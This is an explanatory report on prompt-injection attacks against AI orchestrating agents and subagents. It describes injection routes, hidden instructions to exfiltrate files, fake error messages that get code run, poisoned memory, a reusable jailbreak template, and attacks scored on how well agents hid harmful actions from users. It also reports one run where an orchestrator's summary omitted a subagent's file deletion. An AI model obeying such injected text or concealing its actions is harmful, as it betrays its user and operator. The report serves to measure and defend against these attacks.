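# How often AI orchestrating agents are actually compromised

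## What counts as a compromised orchestrator, and what is the base rate a rate of?

An orchestrating agent, or orchestrator, is an AI system that plans a task and delegates parts of it to other AI agents, called subagents. Developers use orchestrators for jobs that divide easily, such as checking software for security flaws, missing tests and poor style at the same time. Because the orchestrator directs the subagents, an attacker who takes control of it may be able to use them all. Attackers usually take control through prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system follow their instructions. An orchestrator is compromised when it acts on such instructions against those of its user or its operator, the person or company that set it up.

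How often orchestrators are compromised matters to anyone deciding how far a subagent should trust its orders, or what an orchestrator may do without a person's approval. Published attack success rates run from under 1% to 100%, partly because models and attacks differ and partly because the rates measure different things.

### An orchestrator at work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done. Tools are the services it can operate, such as a mailbox or a calendar. An orchestrator can also hand work to other agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a lead agent that receives a task, does some of it directly and assigns the rest to subagents. Each subagent works in its own context window, which is the text available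 to a model at one time, then returns condensed findings and terminates. The lead agent combines these findings into a final answer.

An office assistant built this way might have an orchestrator that can read the user's email and open web pages but cannot send anything. The orchestrator directs a subagent that can open the company's file store and send files. The user asks the assistant to go through the week's mail and send suppliers the documents they need. The orchestrator finds a request for a price list, checks the supplier's website for the right address, and instructs the subagent to send the list there. The subagent sends it and reports success, and the orchestrator tells the user.

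Neither agent sees everything the other saw. The subagent receives an instruction without the email that prompted it, and the orchestrator receives a report without seeing the file being sent. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that passes between agents, such as the contents of a document, from the metadata (status reports, error messages and progress updates). The orchestrator uses the metadata to decide which agent should act next, so a false error message can redirect the whole system even if the orchestrator treats every document with suspicion.

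### How an attacker's text gets in

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by the attacker's relation to the victim. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the operator's. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the system later retrieves. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls a type of indirect injection "agent hijacking". The post attributes the weakness to the design of current agents, which generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input.

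In the office assistant, an indirect injection might be an email that looks like a supplier's inquiry. The email also contains an instruction for the reader to send the contracts folder to an outside address, written in white on a white background so the user can't see it. Anthropic gives nearly the same example in its account of browser agents, where the hidden text contains an instruction to forward any email containing the word "confidential".

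A rate that pools direct and indirect injection can mislead. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents with both indirect injection, where the hostile content is in the page, and direct injection, where hostile text is appended to the user's own request. Agents running on two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, clicked on the injected page elements at most 5.4% and 2.3% of the time, respectively, for any type of page attack. Hostile text in the request succeeded about a third of the time against both.

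An attacker's text can reach the orchestrator by five routes.

- User input. The user need not be hostile, since people paste in text and links they have not inspected. The security firm Trail of Bits built a demonstration, published in Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, in which the end of a pasted web address carried the attack. The system's security check covered only content arriving from the web, so it missed the instruction.
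- Tool output. This covers the emails, web pages, files and database records that the orchestrator reads in the course of its work.
- A subagent's report. In an attack by Triedman and colleagues, a file contained a fake error message claiming that the file would open only if run as a program. The file-reading agent relayed the message, and the orchestrator told another agent to run the file, which gave the attacker control of the computer. Computer security has an old name for the subagent's position here, the "confused deputy": a trusted party that passes on an outsider's request as if it were its own.
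- Stored memory. In another Trail of Bits demonstration, a web page induced an agent to save a false user preference: hand any code found on a website to the code-running agent, without asking. The harm came later, when the user had the agent visit a different page that contained code.
- Configuration and tool descriptions. An orchestrator learns what its tools do from short texts that accompany them, and whoever writes those texts can put instructions there. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, include such poisoned descriptions among 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system.

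These routes require different kinds of access. Anyone can email the office assistant, but to poison a tool description, an attacker must write or alter software that the operator installs.

### Degrees of compromise

Hostile text in the context window gives an attacker a foothold, but Brodt and colleagues stress that it does not by itself guarantee exploitation. If the orchestrator reads the white text and sends the supplier only the price list, the attack has failed.

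An agent can act on an injected instruction without fully carrying it out. Huang and colleagues recorded whether agents responded to an injected pop-up and, separately, whether the attacker's goal was in effect when the run ended. Across eight models, the agents engaged with 52.4% of the pop-ups, but only 17.1% of those attacks ultimately succeeded. They also identified cases where an agent did what the attacker wanted and then reversed it. A reversal helps if the harm was a changed account setting, but not if the agent has already sent contracts to an outsider.

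The mildest outcome that counts as compromise is a distorted report. The orchestrator takes no outward action, but on the attacker's instruction it tells the user something false or leaves something out. This is much easier for attackers to achieve than a change in the outside world. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, allowed researchers up to 64 attempts at each task. Against Claude Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 40.57% of the tasks where the goal was only to alter the agent's answer, and on 7.90% of those where it was to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. The success rate therefore differed about fivefold for Claude Sonnet 5 and threefold for GPT-5.5, depending on which outcome counted as a success.

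A single unauthorised action, such as sending the contracts folder, is next in severity. Attackers often combine such an action with a distorted report, because they gain from keeping the user unaware. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketing email that instructs an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. Actions also vary widely in harm. CAISI points out that an average success rate gives an innocuous email to a stranger the same weight as the theft of a user's largest files.

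Lasting control is the most serious degree. Brodt and colleagues divide it into two stages. In the first, the attacker's instructions survive in memory or stored documents and take effect again in later sessions. An office assistant with a planted note saying "copy supplier correspondence to this address" would leak mail as long as the note stayed in place. In the second, the stored instructions tell the system to keep fetching new orders from the internet, so the attacker can change its behaviour at will.

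### Cases that resemble compromise

The contracts folder could also reach the wrong person without an attacker, if the orchestrator misread "the documents they need" and sent too much. Anthropic treats misread intentions and prompt injection as separate risks, and the definition of compromise covers only injection. The two can look identical from outside, but researchers can tell them apart by running the same task without the attack. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, includes this control. On a paper-review task, one model produced the attacker's preferred result 3% of the time without an injection and every time with one. Records of real use rarely include such a control, which makes it harder to count agents that misbehaved on their own.

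An orchestrator can also pass on a falsehood without being compromised. Suppose a fraudster writes that the supplier has moved, and the orchestrator gives the subagent the new address. It is still trying to do what the user asked, and a human clerk could make the same mistake. But the difference between deception and compromise can be small. The fake error message used by Triedman and colleagues contained a false claim about a file, and the orchestrator that believed it was still trying to open that file for the user. This case counts as compromise because the message also contained a command to run the file, and the orchestrator had it carried out. Someone who classed it as deception would get a lower rate from the same events.

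Sometimes the subagents are compromised and the orchestrator is not. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a run in which a user wanted advice on Python from a local page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. One subagent fetched the page and deleted the file. Another, assigned to verify the work, confirmed the page's contents and followed the same instruction. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that did not mention the deletion. It had followed no instruction from the attacker, so the run would belong in a count of compromised systems but not in a count of compromised orchestrators.

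### Per attack, per task, per session, per deployment

The same events can yield very different rates. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 counted as successes, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Attacks succeeded against every model at least once, so the rate by model is 100%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists the success against every model among its key findings.

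Many tests measure the compromise rate per task or scenario, so it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. CAISI ran five malicious tasks against an agent built on a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% with a single attempt and 80% with 25. If every task had been equally likely to succeed and every attempt independent, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100%. It reached only 80% because some tasks succeeded far more easily than others.

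The gaps are much wider outside the laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs the office assistant for a year and it handles 100,000 sessions of ten tasks each. Fifty of those sessions each include one email with injected instructions, and in one of the fifty the orchestrator obeys and has the contracts sent.

| Unit | Compromised | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | 50 | 2% |
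| Task | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Session | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Deployment | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four rates are correct. A model developer comparing two versions wants the rate per attack, while an insurer covering the company for the year cares whether the deployment suffers any compromise at all. A subagent that has just been told to send a file needs to know how often instructions like this one come from a compromised orchestrator, and the rates per task and per session come closest to that.

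The share of compromised sessions can be much higher if an attacker keeps control after the first attack. If the one successful email had planted a note in the assistant's memory at the end of March, and the orchestrator had acted on it in every session afterwards, about 75,000 of the 100,000 sessions would have been compromised, though the rate per attack would still be 2%. A single poisoned page can also compromise every user whose system retrieves it, as Brodt and colleagues note.

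The base rate of compromise is the share of all real sessions, with or without an attack, in which the orchestrator is compromised. Tests instead present the agent with an attack and record how often it works. *LongPIBench* computes its success rate over contaminated inputs only, and Anthropic reports its browser results as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. Estimating a base rate from such figures also requires knowing how often real sessions contain an attack.

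Risk analysts made this distinction long before AI agents existed. The risk assessment guide from NIST, the US standards agency, separates the likelihood that someone launches an attack from the likelihood that a launched attack does harm. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* illustrates this with attempts to knock a website offline. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) likewise treats how common injections are on the public web and how well they work as separate questions.

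Dziemian and colleagues describe their contest results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. Their attackers could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. For the office assistant, trials with planted emails could establish the 2%, but finding the 50 sessions in 100,000 would require examining the mail and web pages that the assistant actually read.

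## How often do attacks succeed against agents in public benchmarks and red-teaming contests?

On a benchmark that both Anthropic and OpenAI use, a single planted attack succeeds against the most resistant models less than 1% of the time. In a simulated online shop, agents running on older models carried out about half of the attacks they faced. Much of the difference comes from which attacks the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed and what they counted as a success.

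### How a test is built

Each test case pairs a harmless task from a user with an instruction planted where the agent will read it. A judge, which may be a simple program or another AI model, then decides whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, placed such cases in simulated environments that change as the agent acts, and developers still build tests on it.

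Reflection AI, which makes models that anyone can download, tested 11 models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each model went through 949 attacked episodes that used AgentDojo's tasks and standard attack. In every episode, the agent encountered text, such as the body of an email, containing a message worded as though it came from the user. The message told the agent to complete the attacker's goal first, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. The testers scored the user's task and the attacker's goal separately because an agent can complete both.

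The attack never worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3. It worked 3.1% of the time on Reflection AI's own model, Beam, and 43.4% of the time on Inkling 1T. Zero successes in 949 episodes is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and that bound applies only to this one message. A low rate can also mean that the agent often fails to complete tasks. Nemotron 3 Ultra followed just 1.2% of the injections, but it completed only 61% of users' tasks when it wasn't under attack, and Reflection AI warns that the model's low rate is partly due to not acting at all.

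The test used the same wording for every model and never revised it after a failure. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Beam harder, using an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few individual attempts succeeded, but in most scenarios the attacker found at least one injection that worked.

### Gray Swan's contest

People can also revise failed attacks, and contests pay them to do it. This is a form of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues analysed roughly 272,000 attempts from one such contest, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which ran for three weeks in late 2025 and offered $40,000 in prizes.

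The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, four of which they used only in a pilot round. In 18 the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, finance or home automation, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario was a prepared conversation that ended with a piece of outside data, such as a product review or a code comment, with a gap for the attacker's text. The agent then took one turn, in which it could use its tools several times. The harmful action was always closely related to the agent's task. For example, the attacker might have to get an agent that was fixing a bug to insert a backdoor into the program.

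An attack usually had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model then scored how well the agent's final response to the user concealed the attack. If the agent sent the contracts folder to a stranger but told the user about it, the attack failed. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the second judge. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of such cases passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% figures measure how often each agent obeyed the attacker, whether or not the user would find out.

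Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Across all models, attacks worked 4.82% of the time on agents using tools, 3.13% on agents operating a computer and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the rate for coding agents may be lower because their scenarios came from real transcripts and so more closely resembled the models' safety training.

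The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the success rates. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers each, so the weaker models did not simply attract more attackers. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and the rates depend heavily on their skill and on how many failed drafts they made. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, and most models ran without extended reasoning (working through a problem before answering). Both choices probably raised the rates. When the researchers later reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

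The success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. They also reused successful attacks. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording.

### What happens to a rate when testers keep only the winners

A contest is slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so the organisers turned the winning attacks into a fixed test. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on every model again. The attack success rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These roughly fivefold increases came only from excluding attempts that had never worked on any model, since the models themselves were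 unchanged.

Success rates also depend on which models the attacks first succeeded against. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the set came from weak models because they fail more often, with 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

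Reusing the winning attacks also puts models that took part in the contest at a disadvantage, since they face attacks that people wrote against them. Opus 4.5's 2.5% is about 67 successful attacks. At least 22 of those were probably repeats of the 44 that had already succeeded against it, because attacks on Claude models worked again at least half the time. Still, many winning attacks failed on a second try against the same model, so a success in the contest was partly luck.

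Another bias works in the opposite direction and grows with time. A newer model may score well on an old set of attacks partly because its developer trained it against similar ones. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models and on openly available models to train defences, and withholds the rest. Gray Swan has kept running the contest in 2026 with new scenarios, which limits the problem.

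A selected set of attacks overstates how often an attacker's first draft would succeed. It is a better estimate for attackers who copy an attack already known to work, as the contestants did with the simulation template.

### Scores on the fixed benchmark

The first set of attacks that developers used to compare their 2026 models came from the contest held early that year. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers chose because the attacks worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds in 1, 10 or 15 attempts at a scenario. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a later set of 1,810 attacks, which adds material from the April contest.

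| Model | Attacks in the set | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,130 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 1,130 | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,130 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,130 | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,130 | – | 43.9% |
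| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | – | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, and its score is seven points higher on the later set. The new attacks are the obvious explanation, but other factors may have contributed. OpenAI cautions that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of them, and the two companies may have used different settings. The gap between Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% is not a reliable measure of how the two models differ, partly because Astra faced a set on which its predecessor did worse. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included some.

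Progress within each company is easier to judge because the attacks stay the same. Opus 5's attack success rate at 15 attempts was almost two thirds lower than Opus 4.8's, and Astra's was more than two thirds lower than Sol's. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the benchmark.

Fixed benchmarks also become less useful over time. Anthropic's previous benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), came from an earlier Gray Swan contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic retired it in 2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible result for several releases, so the scores no longer distinguished one model from the next.

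### Why a hundred attempts are not a hundred independent chances

ART still shows the effect of repetition most clearly, because its scores go up to 100 attempts. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The benchmark combines indirect injections with direct ones and with attempts to make a model produce forbidden content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 shows that success rates all rose when testers added those other attacks to the indirect ones. The figures are therefore a better guide to the effect of repetition than to the success rate of indirect injection.

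If every attempt independently had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. This is slightly above the actual rate for ten attempts and far above it for a hundred.

As with CAISI's result with 25 attempts, the reason is that 4.7% is an average over very different scenarios. Suppose that 37% of the scenarios resisted every attack, and that each attempt at any of the others had a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as published. After a hundred attempts, nearly all the vulnerable scenarios would have been compromised, and further attempts would add almost nothing. Real scenarios surely vary more smoothly than this, and we can't tell from the published scores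 whether the last 37% are immune or would be compromised once in several thousand attempts. Both would give about the same score at a hundred attempts, but in the second case an attacker who could make a million attempts would almost certainly succeed.

The contest gives direct evidence of such variation. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of more than 300 per scenario, but failed to beat it in 24 of the 37 scenarios. Attacks also resemble one another, so when one fails, others based on the same idea are likely to fail too.

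Attack success rates on the newer benchmark also rose less over repeated attempts than they would have if the attempts were independent. The rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% at one attempt to 20.0% at 15, compared with 38% if attempts were independent. The rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 0.5% to 5.5%, compared with 7.2%, and the rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% to 2.0%, compared with 3.0%.

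The average score per attempt can be used to estimate how many real-world attacks will succeed. If the office assistant receives 100 injected emails and each has on average a 4.7% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 4.7, whether or not the attempts are independent. When they are dependent, the successes cluster in the deployments and tasks that are easy to attack, while others have none. A company that wants to know how many of its assistants will be compromised at least once therefore needs the score for many attempts. Applying the formula to the average would badly overestimate the number.

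Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent, the result would suggest a success rate below about 0.05% for attacks of that kind. He argues that these failures guarantee nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

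### Why a shopping benchmark gives rates near 50%

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates. Its benchmark, StakeBench, uses a working copy of an online shop in which the attacker can write only reviews, ratings and product information, as a reviewer or seller could. The researchers ran each of the 264 attack cases three times on four agents, which combined two browser systems (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) with two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Of the 3,168 runs, 1,872 used indirect injection.

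| Browser system | Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% |

The models StakeBench tested are older than those at the top of the Gray Swan table, which probably explains much of the gap between 50% and 0.2%. Age cannot explain all of it, because GPT-5 also took part in the 2025 contest and carried out the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts there. That figure does not depend on concealment, so StakeBench's looser scoring of concealment does not explain the rest of the gap. StakeBench's use of an AI model to judge whether attacks succeeded does not explain it either, because the model's verdicts agreed with human ones in about 91% of the runs that people checked.

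A better explanation is that the attackers wanted different things. Many StakeBench attacks ask for something close to what the user wants anyway, such as buying a different product of the same type. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the attacker's goal in one template:

| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a product in the category the user wanted | 70.83% | 79.17% |
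| Buy a product in another category | 30.56% | 27.78% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.56% | 27.78% |

When a user asks for a good coffee machine, the choice is left to the agent, and reviews are a legitimate source of advice. The agent therefore has much less reason to suspect a planted recommendation than a code comment telling it to add a backdoor to a program. Some of these cases are borderline between compromise and ordinary deception. In a separate small trial, the researchers changed only the picture of one soft-drink pack, adding false promotional claims. Agents chose that pack 10% of the time before the change and 76.67% of the time after it.

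The two tests also use different denominators. The contest counts every attempt, including rough drafts that participants abandoned, while StakeBench counts only finished attacks. StakeBench's designers tried a much larger pool of attacks on two other models and discarded a large fraction as unrealistic, repetitive or hard to score. Unlike Gray Swan, they did not say that they selected attacks for success, but removing unusable drafts would also raise the success rate.

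Small details of the page can matter as much as the choice of model. One template used a hostile review to make the agent cancel an order. The attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 55.56% of runs when the review had a matching low rating, but in only 19.44% when it had a high rating that contradicted its text. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 86.11% of runs with either rating. GPT-5's lower rate for mismatched reviews would not help much in practice, because whoever writes the review also picks the rating.

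StakeBench's rates still understate how susceptible agents are, because an agent that fails to reach the injected text never reads the attack. One group of attacks succeeded 70.8% of the time when BrowserUse had to complete the whole shopping task, and 97.2% of the time when the researchers started it directly at the injected text. Wang and colleagues conclude that their figures are a lower bound for a more capable agent, which would reach the attack more reliably. That holds only if the more capable agent is just as easy to persuade, and on Gray Swan's benchmark, newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI are much harder to persuade than older ones.

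## Why does the same model score near zero in one test and high in another?

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on Gray Swan's benchmark. A month later, Anthropic published a browser test in which 29.7% of attempts to hijack the same model succeeded. The browser test used different attacks and a different environment. Changing either can raise or lower the success rate by a factor of ten or more, as can changing the safeguards around the model, such as software that detects injected text.

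Anthropic publishes a system card, a document of test results, with each major model. The cards include several tests that were repeated with only one or two conditions changed, which gives some idea of how much each condition matters. Most of these tests allow many attempts at each scenario and measure both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

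### Coding, desktop and browser

In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on three surfaces. For coding and desktop work the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that searches for injections that work and learns from its results. For the browser, Anthropic used an attacker of its own. These are the results with extended reasoning on and no safeguards:

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
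|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Desktop | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Browser | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% |

Several features of desktops and browsers help an attacker. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document and advertisement can carry an instruction, and that a browser agent can respond in many ways, such as filling in forms or downloading files. The input format probably matters too. A coding agent mostly receives text through its tools, so the surrounding software can mark where a file begins and ends. A desktop agent receives a screenshot, in which an attacker's pop-up can look exactly like a real dialog box.

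Detectors also seem to work less well for desktop use than for coding. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in May, its safeguards cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% on the desktop. The number of desktop scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight out of 14, but this increase is no more than chance, since the eighth scenario had one success in 200 attempts with safeguards and none without.

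The surface explains only part of the gap between 0% and 78.6%, because the attackers also differed in strength. Shade's earlier desktop version had stopped finding successful attacks against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger one. Against the earlier version, Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also scored 0% on the desktop. Gray Swan later strengthened the coding attacker, and coding then had the higher success rate. In September, Anthropic reported that the newest coding attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, while the desktop attacker succeeded in 0.18%.

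Comparisons between surfaces are fairer when all the attacks come from the same source. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases on the desktop, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. Agents operating a computer were also easier to hijack than coding agents in the 2025 contest, though by a much smaller margin. Desktops are probably more dangerous, but the February table is not a reliable measure of how much more.

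How text reaches the agent can matter as much as the surface. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness involves text that users paste in themselves, the route Trail of Bits used in its demonstration.

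### Safeguards around the model

Anthropic puts two kinds of safeguard around its agents and calls the combination auto mode. Probes are small detectors, trained on the model's internal activity, that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. A separate classifier checks the actions the model is about to take and blocks dangerous ones. In the office assistant, a probe might flag the hidden text in the supplier's email. If the probe missed it, the classifier might still stop the subagent from sending the contracts folder.

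To test the safeguards in a browser, Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to find new attacks against Opus 4.7, then reused the attacks on other models. The test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Anthropic published these results in July 2026, all with reasoning on:

| Model | No safeguards: attempts | No safeguards: scenarios | Auto mode: attempts | Auto mode: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
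| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

When Opus 4.8 was given the same test in May, the safeguards then in use reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5%, and the share of scenarios with at least one success from 62.8% to 3.9% (five of 129). The drop to one scenario in July may be due to the action classifier, but numbers this small also vary by chance. With reasoning off, successes rose from zero in May to one in July.

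The same kind of protection helped other models much less. In the May test, it cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 40.0% to 4.2% for Opus 4.7, and from 50.7% to 23.6% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives no reason for the difference. Because probes read a model's internal activity, a probe that works well on one model may work poorly on another.

Developers also adjust safeguards to avoid interrupting legitimate work. In February, Anthropic introduced detectors that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. In its browser test, attacks then succeeded against Opus 4.6 in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%), up from one (0.26%). The increase is small and may not be real, but adjusting a safeguard can change its success rate even when the model and the attacker stay the same.

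The table also shows that a more capable model is not always harder to hijack. Anthropic ranks its Mythos models above Sonnet 5 in capability, yet without safeguards, attackers succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 in nearly every test of ability, but coding attacks succeeded against it three times as often (7.03% against 2.34%). More capable models are not always easier to hijack either, since Mythos Preview, an earlier model more capable than Opus 4.8, had an attack success rate of only 5.9% in the May browser test. How each developer trains a model to handle injections probably matters more than the model's general ability. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model designed for quick, repetitive work.

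The half of the table that applies depends on the product. Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used in the July test, always runs the probes, so nobody uses it without safeguards. Some of its users work without auto mode, and their rate should fall between the rates in the two halves. For an orchestrator that another company builds on the same model, the rate depends on the protections that company has added.

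### Which model answered, and whether it reasoned first

Sometimes an attack reaches a different model from the one the user selected. Anthropic runs classifiers that screen for dangerous requests involving hacking or biology, and when one flags a request, an older model may answer instead. In September, Anthropic included this switch throughout its prompt injection tests for the first time, and the effect on Fable 5.1 was surprising.

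In the coding test, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.3% against the less capable Sonnet 5. But the hacking classifier had passed 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, which followed the attacker in 9.77% of them. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 itself and never followed the attacker. The safeguard against hacking had therefore made these attacks more likely to succeed, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the 369 requests it answered did not trigger the hacking classifier and may have contained weaker attacks.

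The switch probably also explains why Opus 5 appeared to get worse over the summer. In July, Shade succeeded against it in 0.56% of coding attempts and in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September the figures were 2.68% and 27 of 40, but this time Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 never handed requests to another model, and its result was the same in both months, which suggests the attacker had not changed.

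Reasoning before acting has a less predictable effect. On the desktop, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. Anthropic had published a rate of 0.39% with reasoning off in July, before Gray Swan discovered that reasoning had been on in those runs too. For Opus 4.8, whose results were not affected by that error, reasoning lowered the rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%.

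### Stronger attackers

An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack based on how the target behaves, removes much of the protection a model gains from training against known attacks. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured the difference in January 2025. AgentDojo's strongest standard attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded in 81% of cases, on user tasks they had not used while writing it.

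Models have improved greatly since then, but a stronger attacker can still turn a low score into a high one. By May 2026, the standard version of Shade could find no successful coding attack against Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and their predecessors. When the models had no safeguards and the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, the stronger version succeeded in 60% of scenarios against Opus 4.7, but in none against Mythos Preview with reasoning. In browser tests, attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded in Anthropic's older automated test, but 31.5% of attempts succeeded when the attacks came from professional red-teamers. The web environments were also more complex in the newer test, so the change of attacker may not explain the whole increase.

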